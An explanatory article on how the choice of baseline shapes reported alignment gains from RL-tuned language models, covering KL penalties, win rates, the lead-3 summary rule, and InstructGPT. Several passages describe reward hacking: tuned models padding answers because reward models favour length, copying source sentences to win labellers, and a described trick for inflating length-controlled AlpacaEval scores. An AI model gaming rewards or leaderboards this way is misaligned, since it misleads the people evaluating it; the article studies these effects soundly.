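# Choosing Baselines to Measure Alignment Gains in Language Models Tuned by Reinforcement Learning

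## Which models are compared, and what a gain means

Reinforcement learning is one method developers use to turn a language model, a program that predicts text, into a usable assistant. The model produces answers, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number (the reward), and training makes high-reward answers more likely. Researchers use it for alignment, which means getting a model to behave as people intend. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) counted a model as aligned if it was helpful, honest and harmless. Their main measure was the preferences of hired labellers.

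A claim that such training improved a model is a claim about a difference between two models. Evaluators score the tuned model, score a second model, and subtract. The second model is the baseline. It may be an earlier version of the tuned model, that same version with a helpful prompt, another company's product, or a rule with no learning in it at all, such as copying the first three sentences of an article and calling them a summary. The size of the gain depends on this choice, and sometimes its sign does too. (Some reinforcement-learning algorithms subtract a quantity from the reward during training and call that a baseline as well. It is an unrelated use of the word.)

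### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

Developers first pretrain a language model on a very large body of text, mostly from the internet. They adjust the model to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. The result, called a pretrained model or base model, continues whatever text it receives. If it receives a question, it may write an answer or a list of further questions, since either can follow a question on a web page.

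The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the pretrained model further to imitate example answers written by people. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts at this stage to fine-tune GPT-3, OpenAI's pretrained model from 2020.

To build a reward for the reinforcement-learning stage, they showed labellers between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts and asked them to rank the answers. They trained a second network, the reward model, on these rankings. It takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, which is higher for answers that labellers would prefer. Then they ran proximal policy optimization (PPO) on 31,000 further prompts with no human labels. The SFT model answered each prompt, the reward model scored the answer, and PPO adjusted the SFT model's weights towards higher scores. This method is called reinforcement learning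 from human feedback (RLHF). Where a program can check an answer, as in much of mathematics, the check can replace the reward model, and the method is then called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

A reward model is only an approximation of what people like, and a model that chases its score without restraint drifts into text that scores well and reads badly. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an earlier OpenAI project on story continuations and summaries, therefore trained on a modified reward:

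R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β log[π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y the answer and r the reward model's score. π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, and ρ(y|x) is the probability that a fixed reference model gives to it. The second term is called the KL penalty because its average is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If π makes an answer 100 times as likely as ρ does and β is 0.05, the penalty is 0.05 × ln 100, or about 0.23, and the answer needs at least that much extra reward to offset it.

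Ziegler and colleagues also give the best possible π under this reward, which is proportional to ρ(y|x)·e^(r(x,y)/β). It multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward, then rescales them. An answer with zero probability under ρ therefore still has zero probability. Real training runs don't reach this optimum, and theirs left a significant gap after two million samples. But the formula helps explain why so many disputes about baselines concern what the starting model could already do with a good prompt or several attempts.

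The KL penalty keeps the tuned model close to ρ during training, but the reported gain is often measured against something else, so readers cannot infer the baseline from the penalty. For their summaries, Ziegler and colleagues used a pretrained GPT-2 model as ρ, and labellers compared the tuned model with that model, an SFT model, human-written summaries and the three-sentence rule. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used an SFT model as ρ, but its headline figures are how often labellers preferred the tuned model's summary to a human's. Ouyang and colleagues also penalised distance from the SFT model. They trained models of three sizes and compared them all with the largest SFT model, which has 175 billion parameters, so the baseline for their smaller models was not the model those had started from.

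### Splitting a gain into steps

Write S for a model's score on some test. The gain is S(tuned) − S(baseline), with both models on the same test items. When the baseline is a bare pretrained model, the gain splits into three steps:

S(RL) − S(pretrained) = [S(prompted) − S(pretrained)] + [S(SFT) − S(prompted)] + [S(RL) − S(SFT)]

The first bracket is the gain from a well-chosen prompt with no training, the second is the further gain from imitation, and the third is the further gain from reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues found that bare GPT-3 performed worst, followed by GPT-3 with a crafted prompt, the SFT model, and finally the models tuned with PPO, which performed best.

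Take an invented test of 100 instructions, where the score is the number that a model follows correctly. The RL-tuned model scores 80.

| Baseline | Its score | Gain of the tuned model | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, bare | 40 | 40 | The whole tuning process |
| Pretrained model, well prompted | 60 | 20 | What training adds to a good prompt |
| SFT model | 75 | 5 | The reinforcement-learning stage |

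All three gains are correct and describe the same tuned model. But reporting the 40-point gain as the effect of reinforcement learning is misleading, because a prompt alone would have produced 20 of those points and imitation another 15.

The right baseline depends on the question. Someone who wants to measure the total effect of the developers' tuning should compare with the pretrained model. Someone deciding whether to train at all should compare with the prompted model, because writing a prompt takes almost no effort. Isolating the effect of reinforcement learning requires a comparison with the SFT model from which the run began, or with the pretrained model if the run skipped SFT. A baseline of a different size or family mixes the effects of training and scale. Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, fixed one pretrained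 model per task for this reason.

The equation holds whatever the intermediate scores are, so this split of the total gain can't show what caused it. No training run passes through a "prompted" stage, and imitation may teach much the same behaviour that the prompt brings out. The split also depends on the quality of the SFT model. If careless demonstrations had left the SFT model at 55 instead of 75, with the final model still at 80, the split would attribute 25 points to reinforcement learning and minus 5 to imitation, though the final model would be no better. A large gain over an SFT model can mean strong reinforcement learning or a weak SFT model, and the gain alone does not distinguish them.

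Stiennon and colleagues point out that their reinforcement learning took a great deal of labellers' time, and that a fair comparison would have spent the same time on writing high-quality demonstrations for a supervised model. They did not do this because they judged it prohibitively expensive. Comparison with their SFT baseline therefore isolates what the extra stage added, but does not show whether spending the same money on demonstrations would have produced a larger gain.

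### What "zero-shot" has meant

Papers often call the untrained comparison a zero-shot baseline, but the term is less precise than it sounds. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, tried to standardize the terms by the number of worked examples in the prompt. Zero-shot meant describing the task without examples, as in an instruction to translate English to French followed by the word "cheese". One-shot added one translated word as an example, and few-shot added several. None of these settings changes the model's weights. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, repeats the definitions with the same translation example.

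The GPT-3 paper introduced the count of examples in the prompt because the older usage of "zero-shot" was, according to a footnote, "potentially ambiguous". Researchers had used the term whenever they didn't update the model's weights, even if the prompt contained many examples. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with a few. A hypothetical tuned model that scored 75% would show a gain of 10.7 points over the score with no examples or 3.8 points over the score with a few, and under the older usage its developers could call either one a gain over zero-shot.

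Early work on tuning by reinforcement learning uses the term "zero-shot baseline" in at least three ways. Ziegler and colleagues added the suffix "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for a summary) to a Reddit post or news article and let the pretrained model continue, without showing it any example summaries. Stiennon and colleagues used the term for a pretrained model whose context they had packed with as many posts and high-quality summaries as would fit. The format allowed this model 1,999 tokens of context, against 512 for the fine-tuned models, which needed no examples. Under the GPT-3 paper's definitions this is a few-shot baseline, and it gives the model much more help than Ziegler's does. Two years later, Ramamurthy and colleagues used the term for prompts designed to elicit each task, with no training data or parameter updates.

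Ziegler and colleagues used the term "zero-shot" even more loosely. For their story-continuation tasks, they fine-tuned GPT-2 on a collection of books, used the result as ρ, and reported it as the zero-shot model. It had no training on human preferences, which was the contrast they wanted, but it was not a bare pretrained model. They also lowered its sampling temperature, which made it favour its most likely tokens, to improve the quality of its text. Gains "over zero-shot" from different papers therefore can't be compared without checking each baseline's prompt, examples and any earlier training.

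### Win rates and the Bradley–Terry model

Many alignment gains can't be measured by subtracting one score from another, because tasks such as summarization have no answer key. Evaluators instead show judges two models' answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judges prefer one model's answer, and 50% means parity. Some evaluators allow ties and count each as half a win, as *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) does. The win rate doesn't measure how much better the preferred answers are, so a model whose answers are always very slightly better could win nearly every time if the judges are attentive.

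Unlike score differences, win-rate margins don't add up across comparisons. If A scores 5 points above B and B scores 20 above C, then A scores 25 above C. But in one comparison by Ziegler and colleagues, labellers preferred the three-sentence rule to the RL-tuned model on 55% of Reddit posts, and preferred the tuned model to the SFT model on 97%. Adding the margins over 50%, which are 5 and 47 points, would give the rule a 102% win rate over the SFT model, while the measured rate was 97%.

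The usual repair is to work with odds. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) traces the method to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry, who rediscovered it in 1952 and gave it their names. Each model i has a strength s_i, and the chance that i beats j is

P(i beats j) = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_i) + e^(s_j))

Rearranged, with w for the win rate of i over j, this becomes

ln[w/(1 − w)] = s_i − s_j

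The left side is the log-odds of winning, so strengths can be added and subtracted like scores. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) use this relation in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* to predict a third win rate from two others. For the summaries, win rates of 55% and 97% correspond to odds of 1.22 to 1 and 32.3 to 1. Multiplying these odds (which adds their logarithms) gives 39.5 to 1, or 97.5%, very close to the win rate from the labellers.

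With many models and many votes, a computer finds the strengths that make the observed results most probable. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), which describes a public site where people vote between two models' answers, treats these strengths as a standard score. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a similar French site, reports them on the Elo scale used in chess, where a gap of 400 points means 10-to-1 odds of winning, or a win rate of about 91%. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for translation between Japanese and English, notes that a win over a strong opponent raises a model's fitted strength more than a win over a weak one, while a plain win rate counts both equally.

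The reward model from the training stage uses the same equation. Ouyang and colleagues trained theirs so that the difference between two rewards is the log-odds that a labeller prefers one answer to the other. On that scale, the KL penalty of 0.23 in the earlier example corresponds to a preference of 56 to 44, so an answer needs at least that advantage for its higher reward to offset the penalty for making it 100 times more likely.

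Under this model, the choice of opponent can also shrink or inflate a gain. A tuned model exactly 1 unit stronger than its SFT model would win 73% of direct contests between them. Against a third model halfway between them, the tuned model would win 62% of contests and the SFT model 38%, a gap of 24 points. Against a weak opponent, 3 units below the SFT model, they would win 98% and 95%, so the gap would fall to 3 points even though neither model had changed. Ouyang and colleagues chose their 175-billion-parameter SFT model as the common opponent because its performance was near the middle of the models they compared.

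All of this assumes that a single score per model is enough to predict judges' preferences, which isn't always true. In the same set of summaries, labellers preferred the RL-tuned model 80% of the time to a version that had both supervised and reinforcement-learning training, and they preferred the three-sentence rule to the RL-tuned model 55% of the time. Together, these results predict that the rule should beat the doubly trained version 83% of the time, but it won 75%. Each figure is based on 1,024 posts, so sampling error doesn't readily explain the eight-point gap. Xu and colleagues found similar departures when language models are the judges, large enough that changing the baseline can change the ranking. A direct comparison of two models is therefore safer evidence than a figure calculated from their results against a third.

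## Summaries judged by people in 2019 and 2020

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues tuned a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. The tuned model clearly beat its baseline at continuing stories. At summarization, it beat the pretrained model, the SFT model and human writers, but lost to the simple rule of copying an article's first three sentences. Partly because of that result, a second OpenAI team with several of the same members redesigned the experiment a year later.

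### Stories in a chosen style

The model received 32 to 64 tokens from a book and wrote about 24 more. Labellers saw four continuations of each excerpt and picked the most positive and happy one or, in a separate experiment, the most vividly descriptive one. Five thousand choices were enough to train a useful reward model. The final test used 1,024 new excerpts with three labellers each. The majority preferred the tuned model to the "zero-shot" model on 88% of excerpts for sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness. Models trained on 20,000 choices did only slightly better, beating the 5,000-choice models 52% to 48% for sentiment and 53% to 47% for descriptiveness.

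This "zero-shot" model is a good baseline for measuring what the preference training added, because it is the same book-trained GPT-2 that the reinforcement learning started from. If the baseline had been the original GPT-2, which was trained mostly on web pages, some of the margin might have come from the books alone. None of the published comparisons includes a prompt asking for cheerful text, so the result does not show whether such a prompt would have worked as well.

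Ziegler and colleagues tested a cheaper source of reward by tuning another model on the score of a classifier they had trained to recognise positive Amazon reviews. Labellers preferred the model tuned on human feedback for 77% of excerpts.

### The rule that copies three sentences

To test summarisation, the researchers used Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The model read up to 500 tokens and wrote up to 75. Labellers made 60,000 choices for each dataset during training, so the reward model kept learning from the newest summaries. The researchers shortened summaries from the three-sentence rule, known as lead-3, in the same way as the models' summaries, so lead-3 summaries occasionally had only two sentences.

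| Baseline | Tuned model preferred, Reddit | Tuned model preferred, news |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained GPT-2 with a "TL;DR:" suffix | 96% | 91% |
| SFT model | 97% | 80% |
| Human-written summaries | 96% | 84% |
| SFT model with reinforcement learning on top | 80% | 74% |
| First three sentences | 45% | 40% |

The last row makes it very hard to defend the conclusion that reinforcement learning taught GPT-2 to summarise better than people do, because a rule with no training did slightly better than the tuned model. Without that row, a reader could reasonably have drawn that conclusion, since the tuned model beat its pretrained version, a model trained to imitate human summaries, and the human summaries themselves, each by at least four to one. Labellers also preferred the rule to the human summaries, on 97% of Reddit posts and 89% of news articles, so beating the human summaries was not much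 of an achievement with these labellers.

The tuned model largely learned to copy. It copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news, while the model with both kinds of training did so 6% and 30% of the time. The tuned model was a little more selective than the rule. On news, 78% of its summaries began with the article's first three words, but this fell to 1.4% for articles that opened with a preamble such as "Winner:". It may not have learned to skip preambles from the reward, because the pretrained model skipped them too.

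Copying from the source text made the summaries truthful. The researchers read 30 summaries per model from each dataset and counted those in which the source supported every statement. They also computed ROUGE, an automatic score for how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one.

| Model | Accurate out of 30, Reddit | Accurate out of 30, news | Average ROUGE, Reddit | Average ROUGE, news |
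|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, with suffix | 6 | 6 | 10.6 | 20.6 |
| SFT | 8 | 19 | 11.9 | 31.1 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 11 | 20 | 12.5 | 31.6 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 26 | 29 | 11.2 | 28.7 |
| First three sentences | – | – | 11.8 | 31.6 |

ROUGE nearly reverses the labellers' ranking. It scored the model with reinforcement learning alone below the SFT model on both datasets, and the model trained with both methods highest of the four. A team that relied on ROUGE would have reported that preference training is worth adding after imitation but is a poor substitute for it, while a team that relied on these labellers would have skipped imitation. ROUGE measures closeness to the human summaries, so it favours models that imitate them. The labellers' instructions favoured copying from the text, because they penalised summaries for including information absent from it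 and did not mention copying.

Ziegler and colleagues offer a second explanation. Checking whether a sentence appears in the source is quick, so labellers could work faster by mostly doing that, and the researchers failed to detect it. Agreement was low. When two of the researchers chose the best of four Reddit summaries, they picked the same one about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random choices. Agreement between researchers and labellers was 46% according to the paper's main text, but 38% according to its appendix.

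The size of the rule's lead is uncertain. On Reddit, labellers preferred a model trained on 30,000 labels to the 60,000-label model by 60% to 40%, which the researchers attribute to noise. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the 30,000-label model should have beaten the three-sentence rule on about 55% of posts, so it is safer to call the tuned model and the rule roughly equal on Reddit. On news, the best alternative, trained on 15,000 labels, would still have lost to the rule, winning about 43% of comparisons.

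### A new task and better-trained judges

Stiennon and colleagues dropped news articles from training because simple copying does so well on them, and used them only to test whether models trained on Reddit posts could also summarize news. They kept only Reddit posts whose human-written summary had between 24 and 48 tokens, which left 123,169 posts. They defined the task as writing the best possible summary in fewer than 48 tokens.

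They also changed how they worked with labellers. Instead of collecting labels continuously during training, they sent out large batches and retrained between them. They put new labellers through paid training, answered questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest performers. Before reading the post and comparing two summaries, a labeller had to write down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that the post would have cleared up. The instructions prioritized the essence of the post, then clarity and accuracy. On a sample of two-way choices, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73%. Random choices would agree 50% of the time, so these rates aren't directly comparable with the four-way rates from 2019.

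These judges rated simple copying rules poorly on Reddit posts. The posts, the length limit and the labellers had all changed since 2019, so the reversal can't be attributed to the labellers alone. But the reversal shows that a trivial rule is hard to beat only under some conditions, so researchers have to rerun that baseline whenever they change the task or the judges. Tuning also hadn't made the new model copy more. Measured by overlapping word pairs, the 6.7-billion-parameter version shared 46% of its summary with the post, compared with 49% for the SFT model of the same size and 61% for the pretrained one.

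The baselines also changed. Reinforcement learning now began from an SFT model, and the researchers scored every model by how often labellers preferred its summary to the poster's own. A tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 61%, while a supervised model ten times larger scored 43%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the small tuned model would win about 67% of direct comparisons with the larger one.

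Using a larger supervised model made the test harder, but it also mixed the effects of size and training. Still, if extra size helps a supervised model at all, the small model improved on its own starting model by more than it improved on the large one.

Stiennon and colleagues also took care to make the supervised baseline strong. They tried at least seven learning rates for each supervised model and sampled from all models at the temperature that worked best. They then trained a supervised model the same way on news articles, where published results existed. It scored 42.5 on ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, against 42.0 for the best summarisation system of mid-2019 and 43.5 for T5, a newer Google model.

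This is useful evidence that the recipe was competent, though it concerns a different dataset and a metric that the researchers criticise in the same paper. ROUGE matched labellers' preferences about 57% of the time on pairs of summaries from the supervised models, but only about 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance, on pairs from the tuned model. The researchers also disclose that they trained the supervised Reddit models with less precise weights than the tuned ones, which slightly handicapped the baseline. They estimate that fixing this would have helped the baseline less than making it 20% larger.

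The more serious limit on the baseline was its training data. A supervised model that imitated Reddit posters perfectly would score 50%, because labellers would be comparing two summaries of the same quality. The 43% therefore shows how well a model can do by imitating hurried Reddit posters rather than careful labellers.

### Removing the effect of length

The tuned models had also learned to write summaries close to the 48-token limit, longer than the human-written ones. Longer summaries can cover more of the post, and labellers saw the largest improvement in coverage. It was therefore unclear how much of the gain came from length alone.

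Stiennon and colleagues answered it with a logistic regression on two features, the identity of the models and the logarithm of the ratio of the two summaries' lengths. This amounts to adding a term to the Bradley–Terry equation. For summaries from models A and B with lengths L_A and L_B,

ln[w/(1 − w)] = s_A − s_B + c·ln(L_A/L_B)

The weight w and the strengths s mean the same as before, and c is the effect of length. The regression finds the values that best fit all the comparisons. It can separate strength from length because lengths vary from post to post. If A wins more often when its summary is longer, c is positive.

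To get the corrected win rate, set the two lengths equal. The ratio is then 1, its logarithm is 0, and the length term disappears:

w* = 1/(1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

In an invented example, the tuned model's summary is 20% longer than the human one on three quarters of the posts, and it wins 70% of those comparisons. On the rest, it is 10% shorter and wins 60%. The raw win rate is 67.5%. The log-odds are 0.847 in the first group and 0.405 in the second, and the logarithms of the length ratios are 0.182 and −0.105. Dividing the difference in log-odds by the difference in log ratios gives c = 0.442/0.287, or about 1.54. Subtracting 1.54 × 0.182 from 0.847 leaves a difference in strength of 0.567, which corresponds to a win rate of 64%. Length therefore accounts for about 3.5 points of the raw win rate.

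Correcting for length lowered the tuned models' win rates against the human summaries by about 5 percentage points. The tuned 6.7-billion-parameter model still won about 65% of the time. Length explained about a third of its advantage over the supervised model of the same size.

The method needs summaries of overlapping lengths, which is one reason the researchers had restricted the human summaries to between 24 and 48 tokens. Lengths overlapped little on news, where the tuned model, trained only on Reddit, wrote about half as many tokens as models trained on news. For news, the researchers instead used ratings from 1 to 7 and a linear regression to estimate how much the rating rises with each extra 100 characters.

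As in 2019, labellers preferred the three-sentence rule to the human-written news summaries, and the linear version helps explain this puzzling result. The rule's summaries averaged 6.23 and the human ones 5.54, but the rule's were also 50% longer. At equal length, the linear version predicted a rating of 5.68 for the rule, so length accounted for about four fifths of the gap.

The researchers then read the 20 cases, out of a sample of 143, in which the rule beat the human summary by three points or more. In 13, the human summary left out a key point, and in 10 it included information that wasn't in the article. These summaries were highlights from the news sites, often written for people who had already seen the headline. The 2019 labellers may therefore have disliked the human summaries for better reasons than how quickly they could check for copied text.

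A linear correction becomes unreliable far from the observed lengths. The larger tuned model averaged 5.25 on news with summaries of 175 characters, and its rating rose by 0.87 for each extra 100 characters. Extending that line to the rule's 475 characters gives a predicted rating of 7.86 on a scale that ends at 7.

There is also disagreement over what the correction should remove. If the extra words in a summary tell the reader something important, they are part of a real improvement, and removing the effect of length understates the gain. If judges just prefer longer summaries whatever they contain, the raw figure overstates it. The regression can't distinguish these cases because it uses only the length of each summary and which one won.

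### When the reward is mostly length

The 2020 reward model was already biased towards longer summaries. The researchers asked people to improve summaries with small edits. When the edits made a summary longer, human judges preferred the edited version about 89% of the time, and the larger reward model scored it higher about as often. When the edits made a summary shorter, people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% or 66% of the time (the paper gives both figures).

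In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined how much such a bias shapes the tuned model. They trained Llama models with 7 billion parameters on three public preference datasets: WebGPT (answers to general questions, compared by people), Stack (technical answers, ranked by upvotes) and RLCD (conversations with computer-generated preferences). Tuning with PPO lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

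They sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the reward of tuned and SFT answers within each bin. The average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bin, is the gain in reward at constant length. This gain was 2% of the total on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The WebGPT figure is fragile because the tuned and SFT answers had few lengths in common. A run with a stronger KL penalty had more overlap and gave 15%. These percentages are shares of the gain in the reward model's score, so they can't be compared directly with the one third that Stiennon and colleagues found in human preferences.

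Singhal and colleagues also built a trivial baseline for the reward itself. They threw out the reward model and trained on

R*(y) = 1 − |len(y)/L − 1|

where L is a target length. With L set to 156 tokens, an answer of exactly 156 tokens earns 1, and an answer half as long earns 0.5. The content of the answer has no effect on the reward. Language models standing in for human judges then compared each tuned model with its SFT starting model.

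| Win rate against the SFT model | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Reinforcement learning with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of eight SFT answers, no training | 48% | 57% | 52% |

If a learned reward does no better than counting tokens, there is little reason to think it has captured human preferences, even though a win rate of 58% or 63% over the starting model would look like a success by itself. As with the three-sentence rule, the problem becomes clear only in comparison with a baseline that is obviously not a good solution.

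Judging by the last row, a preference for long answers probably doesn't fully explain the stand-in judges' choices. On WebGPT, the longest of eight SFT answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time, whereas the model trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens and won 56%, so the training evidently changed more than length. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty is responsible, because it discourages padding and repetition and may push the model towards more descriptive text. Without the penalty, the length-only win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

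They then tried to prevent the problem during training. They strengthened the KL penalty, penalized length, left out long answers and rescaled the rewards. Where training succeeded, answers were still longer than the SFT model's. Balancing the preference data, so that the longer answer won no more often than the shorter one, worked well on Stack. Answers shrank to 148 tokens, and the judges preferred them to the ordinary tuned model's answers 57% of the time. On RLCD, the judges preferred the answers from balanced training only 44% of the time, and on WebGPT, the reward model trained on balanced data picked the better answer only 53% of the time.

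### Length when language models are the judges

Evaluators increasingly replaced human labellers with language models during 2023, which added another possible source of length bias. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka et al., 2023) compared GPT-4's choices with people's on pairs of conversations. GPT-4 usually agreed when people had chosen the longer conversation, but agreement was low when they had chosen the shorter one. People in this dataset also tended to prefer longer conversations, but GPT-4 did so more strongly.

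Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, measured how much the length of answers affects a published score. AlpacaEval is an automatic test in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed opponent, also a version of GPT-4. The researchers tested the opponent against itself, changing only the prompt. It won 22.9% of the time when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible. A developer whose training made a model wordier could have reported much of that 41-point difference as progress.

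Their correction extends the regression of 2020:

ln[w/(1 − w)] = (θ_m − θ_b) + φ·tanh(Δ/σ) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)·γ_x

The first term is the difference in strength between the model m and the opponent b. In the second term, Δ is the difference in length between their answers, and σ is the standard deviation of Δ. The tanh function levels off at 1 and −1, so beyond a certain point extra length has almost no effect. The third term accounts for the difficulty of each instruction x. To get the corrected score, the researchers delete the length term and average the predicted win rate over all instructions. The range of the opponent's win rates against itself then narrows to 41.9–51.6%.

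They compared this with two simpler methods. The length-balanced method averages the win rate on instructions where the model's answer was longer with the win rate where it was shorter. The length-normalised method divides the win rate by a function of the average difference in length. They measured each method's agreement with people by its rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, the public voting site.

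| Method | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Relative spread across prompts for short, normal and long answers | Points gained by cutting bad answers short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Regression | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |

The last column describes a way to cheat. A developer cuts nearly all answers to a few characters and leaves intact only those that are very good and about as long as the opponent's. The correction then treats the failures as an effect of length and predicts that the model would perform extremely well at equal length. This raised one GPT-4 score from 3.7% to 25.9%. The researchers then added a penalty on large values of φ, which lowered the score to 12.2%. The gain in correlation from 0.94 to 0.98 is encouraging, but it is based on only 38 models and has a p-value of 0.07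 in the researchers' test.

Before the correction, an open model that Snorkel had tuned on preferences scored 34.9% and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored 29.0%. The Snorkel model's answers were almost twice as long as Claude's, and after the correction it scored 30.0% and Claude scored 40.4%. Open models tuned by RLHF lost the most places overall, as one would expect if their developers had been optimising for the answer lengths that scored well on the leaderboard.

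The length correction worked less well on some models than the headline example suggests. For the June 2023 version of GPT-4, changing the prompt moved the raw score between 9.4% and 23.2%, and the corrected score between 21.6% and 33.8%. The correction made the spread much smaller relative to the score, but reduced it only from 13.8 to 12.2 points. Some of the remaining spread may reflect real differences in quality, since an answer written to be as concise as possible can leave out things the reader wanted. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes evaluators want to compare answers as if they were equally long, and that they tested it only on fairly simple instructions in English. Other surface features that sway judges, such as lists, would need their own terms in the regression.

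## InstructGPT against prompted GPT-3 and supervised models

In 2022, OpenAI extended the method from summaries to the tasks its customers requested, including stories, brainstorming, chat and translation. Labellers preferred the resulting InstructGPT models to all five baselines that Ouyang and colleagues tested, but adding a few worked examples to GPT-3's prompt removed much of this lead. InstructGPT also scored below GPT-3 on several standard tests of reading and translation.

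### How the researchers chose the models

The researchers trained two RL-tuned variants. The first, PPO, learns only from the reward model's score and the KL penalty. The second, PPO-ptx, is also trained to predict the next token in GPT-3's pretraining text. "InstructGPT" normally means PPO-ptx.

| Model | What it is | How the researchers chose the final version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Pretrained model | – |
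| Prompted GPT-3 | GPT-3 with a few-shot prefix before each instruction | Best reward-model score among four prefixes |
| SFT | GPT-3 trained on labellers' demonstrations | Best reward-model score |
| FLAN and T0 models | 175B GPT-3 trained on public collections of language tasks | Best reward-model score |
| PPO and PPO-ptx | Supervised model with reinforcement learning on top | Best ratings from people |

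Two of the researchers, Ryan Lowe and Diogo Almeida, held a contest to choose the prefix. Each spent an hour with GPT-3 and submitted their two best prefixes. The reward model scored GPT-3's answers under each prefix, and one of Almeida's scored highest.

The SFT model's error on unseen demonstrations began to rise after one pass through the data, which is normally a reason to stop training. But reward-model scores and human ratings kept improving, so the researchers trained for 16 passes. Stopping after one would have weakened the baseline and made the gain over it look larger.

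FLAN and T0 pair written instructions with public datasets for tasks such as classification and question answering. T0 has 96 million examples and FLAN has 1.2 million, so the researchers cut T0 to one million to make their sizes comparable. Comparing InstructGPT with models trained on these datasets shows whether existing public data would have worked as well as data from paid labellers.

Even the largest InstructGPT started reinforcement learning from a slightly different model than the 175B SFT model used as the common baseline. The starting model was trained for only two passes through the demonstrations, with 10% pretraining text mixed in. The win rate against the SFT model therefore compares longer training on demonstrations with shorter training followed by reinforcement learning, rather than one model before and after reinforcement learning. However, PPO's results did not seem sensitive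 to the exact starting model.

### What a good prompt was worth

These are InstructGPT's win rates in direct comparisons, with their 95% margins of error. The last column converts them to log-odds.

| Baseline (175B) | InstructGPT preferred | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85 ± 3% | 1.73 |
| Prompted GPT-3 | 71 ± 4% | 0.90 |
| SFT | 73.4 ± 2% | 1.02 |
| FLAN | 78 ± 4% | 1.27 |
| T0 | 79 ± 4% | 1.32 |

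Under the Bradley–Terry model, the value of the prefix is a difference in log-odds:

s(prompted) − s(GPT-3) = ln(0.85/0.15) − ln(0.71/0.29) = 1.73 − 0.90 ≈ 0.84

The prefix alone closed 0.84/1.73 of the gap, or about 48%, without any training. If the two sampling errors are independent, the margin of error on that share is about 13 percentage points either way. The share also depends on the scale used. In percentage points above an even 50%, InstructGPT's lead fell from 35 to 21, a 40% reduction.

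The subtraction is valid only if each model has a single strength that holds against every opponent and the prompts and judges were alike in both comparisons. Other figures from the same experiment suggest that these conditions hold only roughly. Against the SFT model, FLAN won 29.8% of the time, T0 won 26.8%, and InstructGPT won 73.4%. From these rates, InstructGPT should beat FLAN 87% of the time and T0 88%, but both measured rates were about nine points lower.

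The order of the baselines is also inconsistent. Labellers ranked the SFT model above prompted GPT-3, yet InstructGPT's win rate was slightly higher against the SFT model. "About half" is therefore a reasonable estimate of what the prefix achieved, but we can't use these figures to divide the other half between imitation and reinforcement learning.

Labellers also preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT model to the 175B GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had the few-shot prefix. This is strong evidence that tuning was an efficient use of OpenAI's compute, since training the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3. But the comparison covers the whole tuning process, so it provides little evidence about the effect of the reinforcement-learning stage.

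### Prompts written for a different model

The test prompts came from customers who were using an early, supervised version of InstructGPT. The researchers excluded every customer whose prompts they had used in training, but the remaining customers were still writing for a model that follows instructions. One of the paper's example prompts is a request to list five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career.

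GPT-3 users had to write their prompts differently. One of their illustrative prompts reads "Baby name ideas for a boy:", followed by a numbered list with two names and an empty third line. The most likely continuation is another name, so GPT-3 does the task without having to recognise an instruction. It can fail badly when given a direct instruction. When the researchers asked in French for a story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 replied with three more story ideas.

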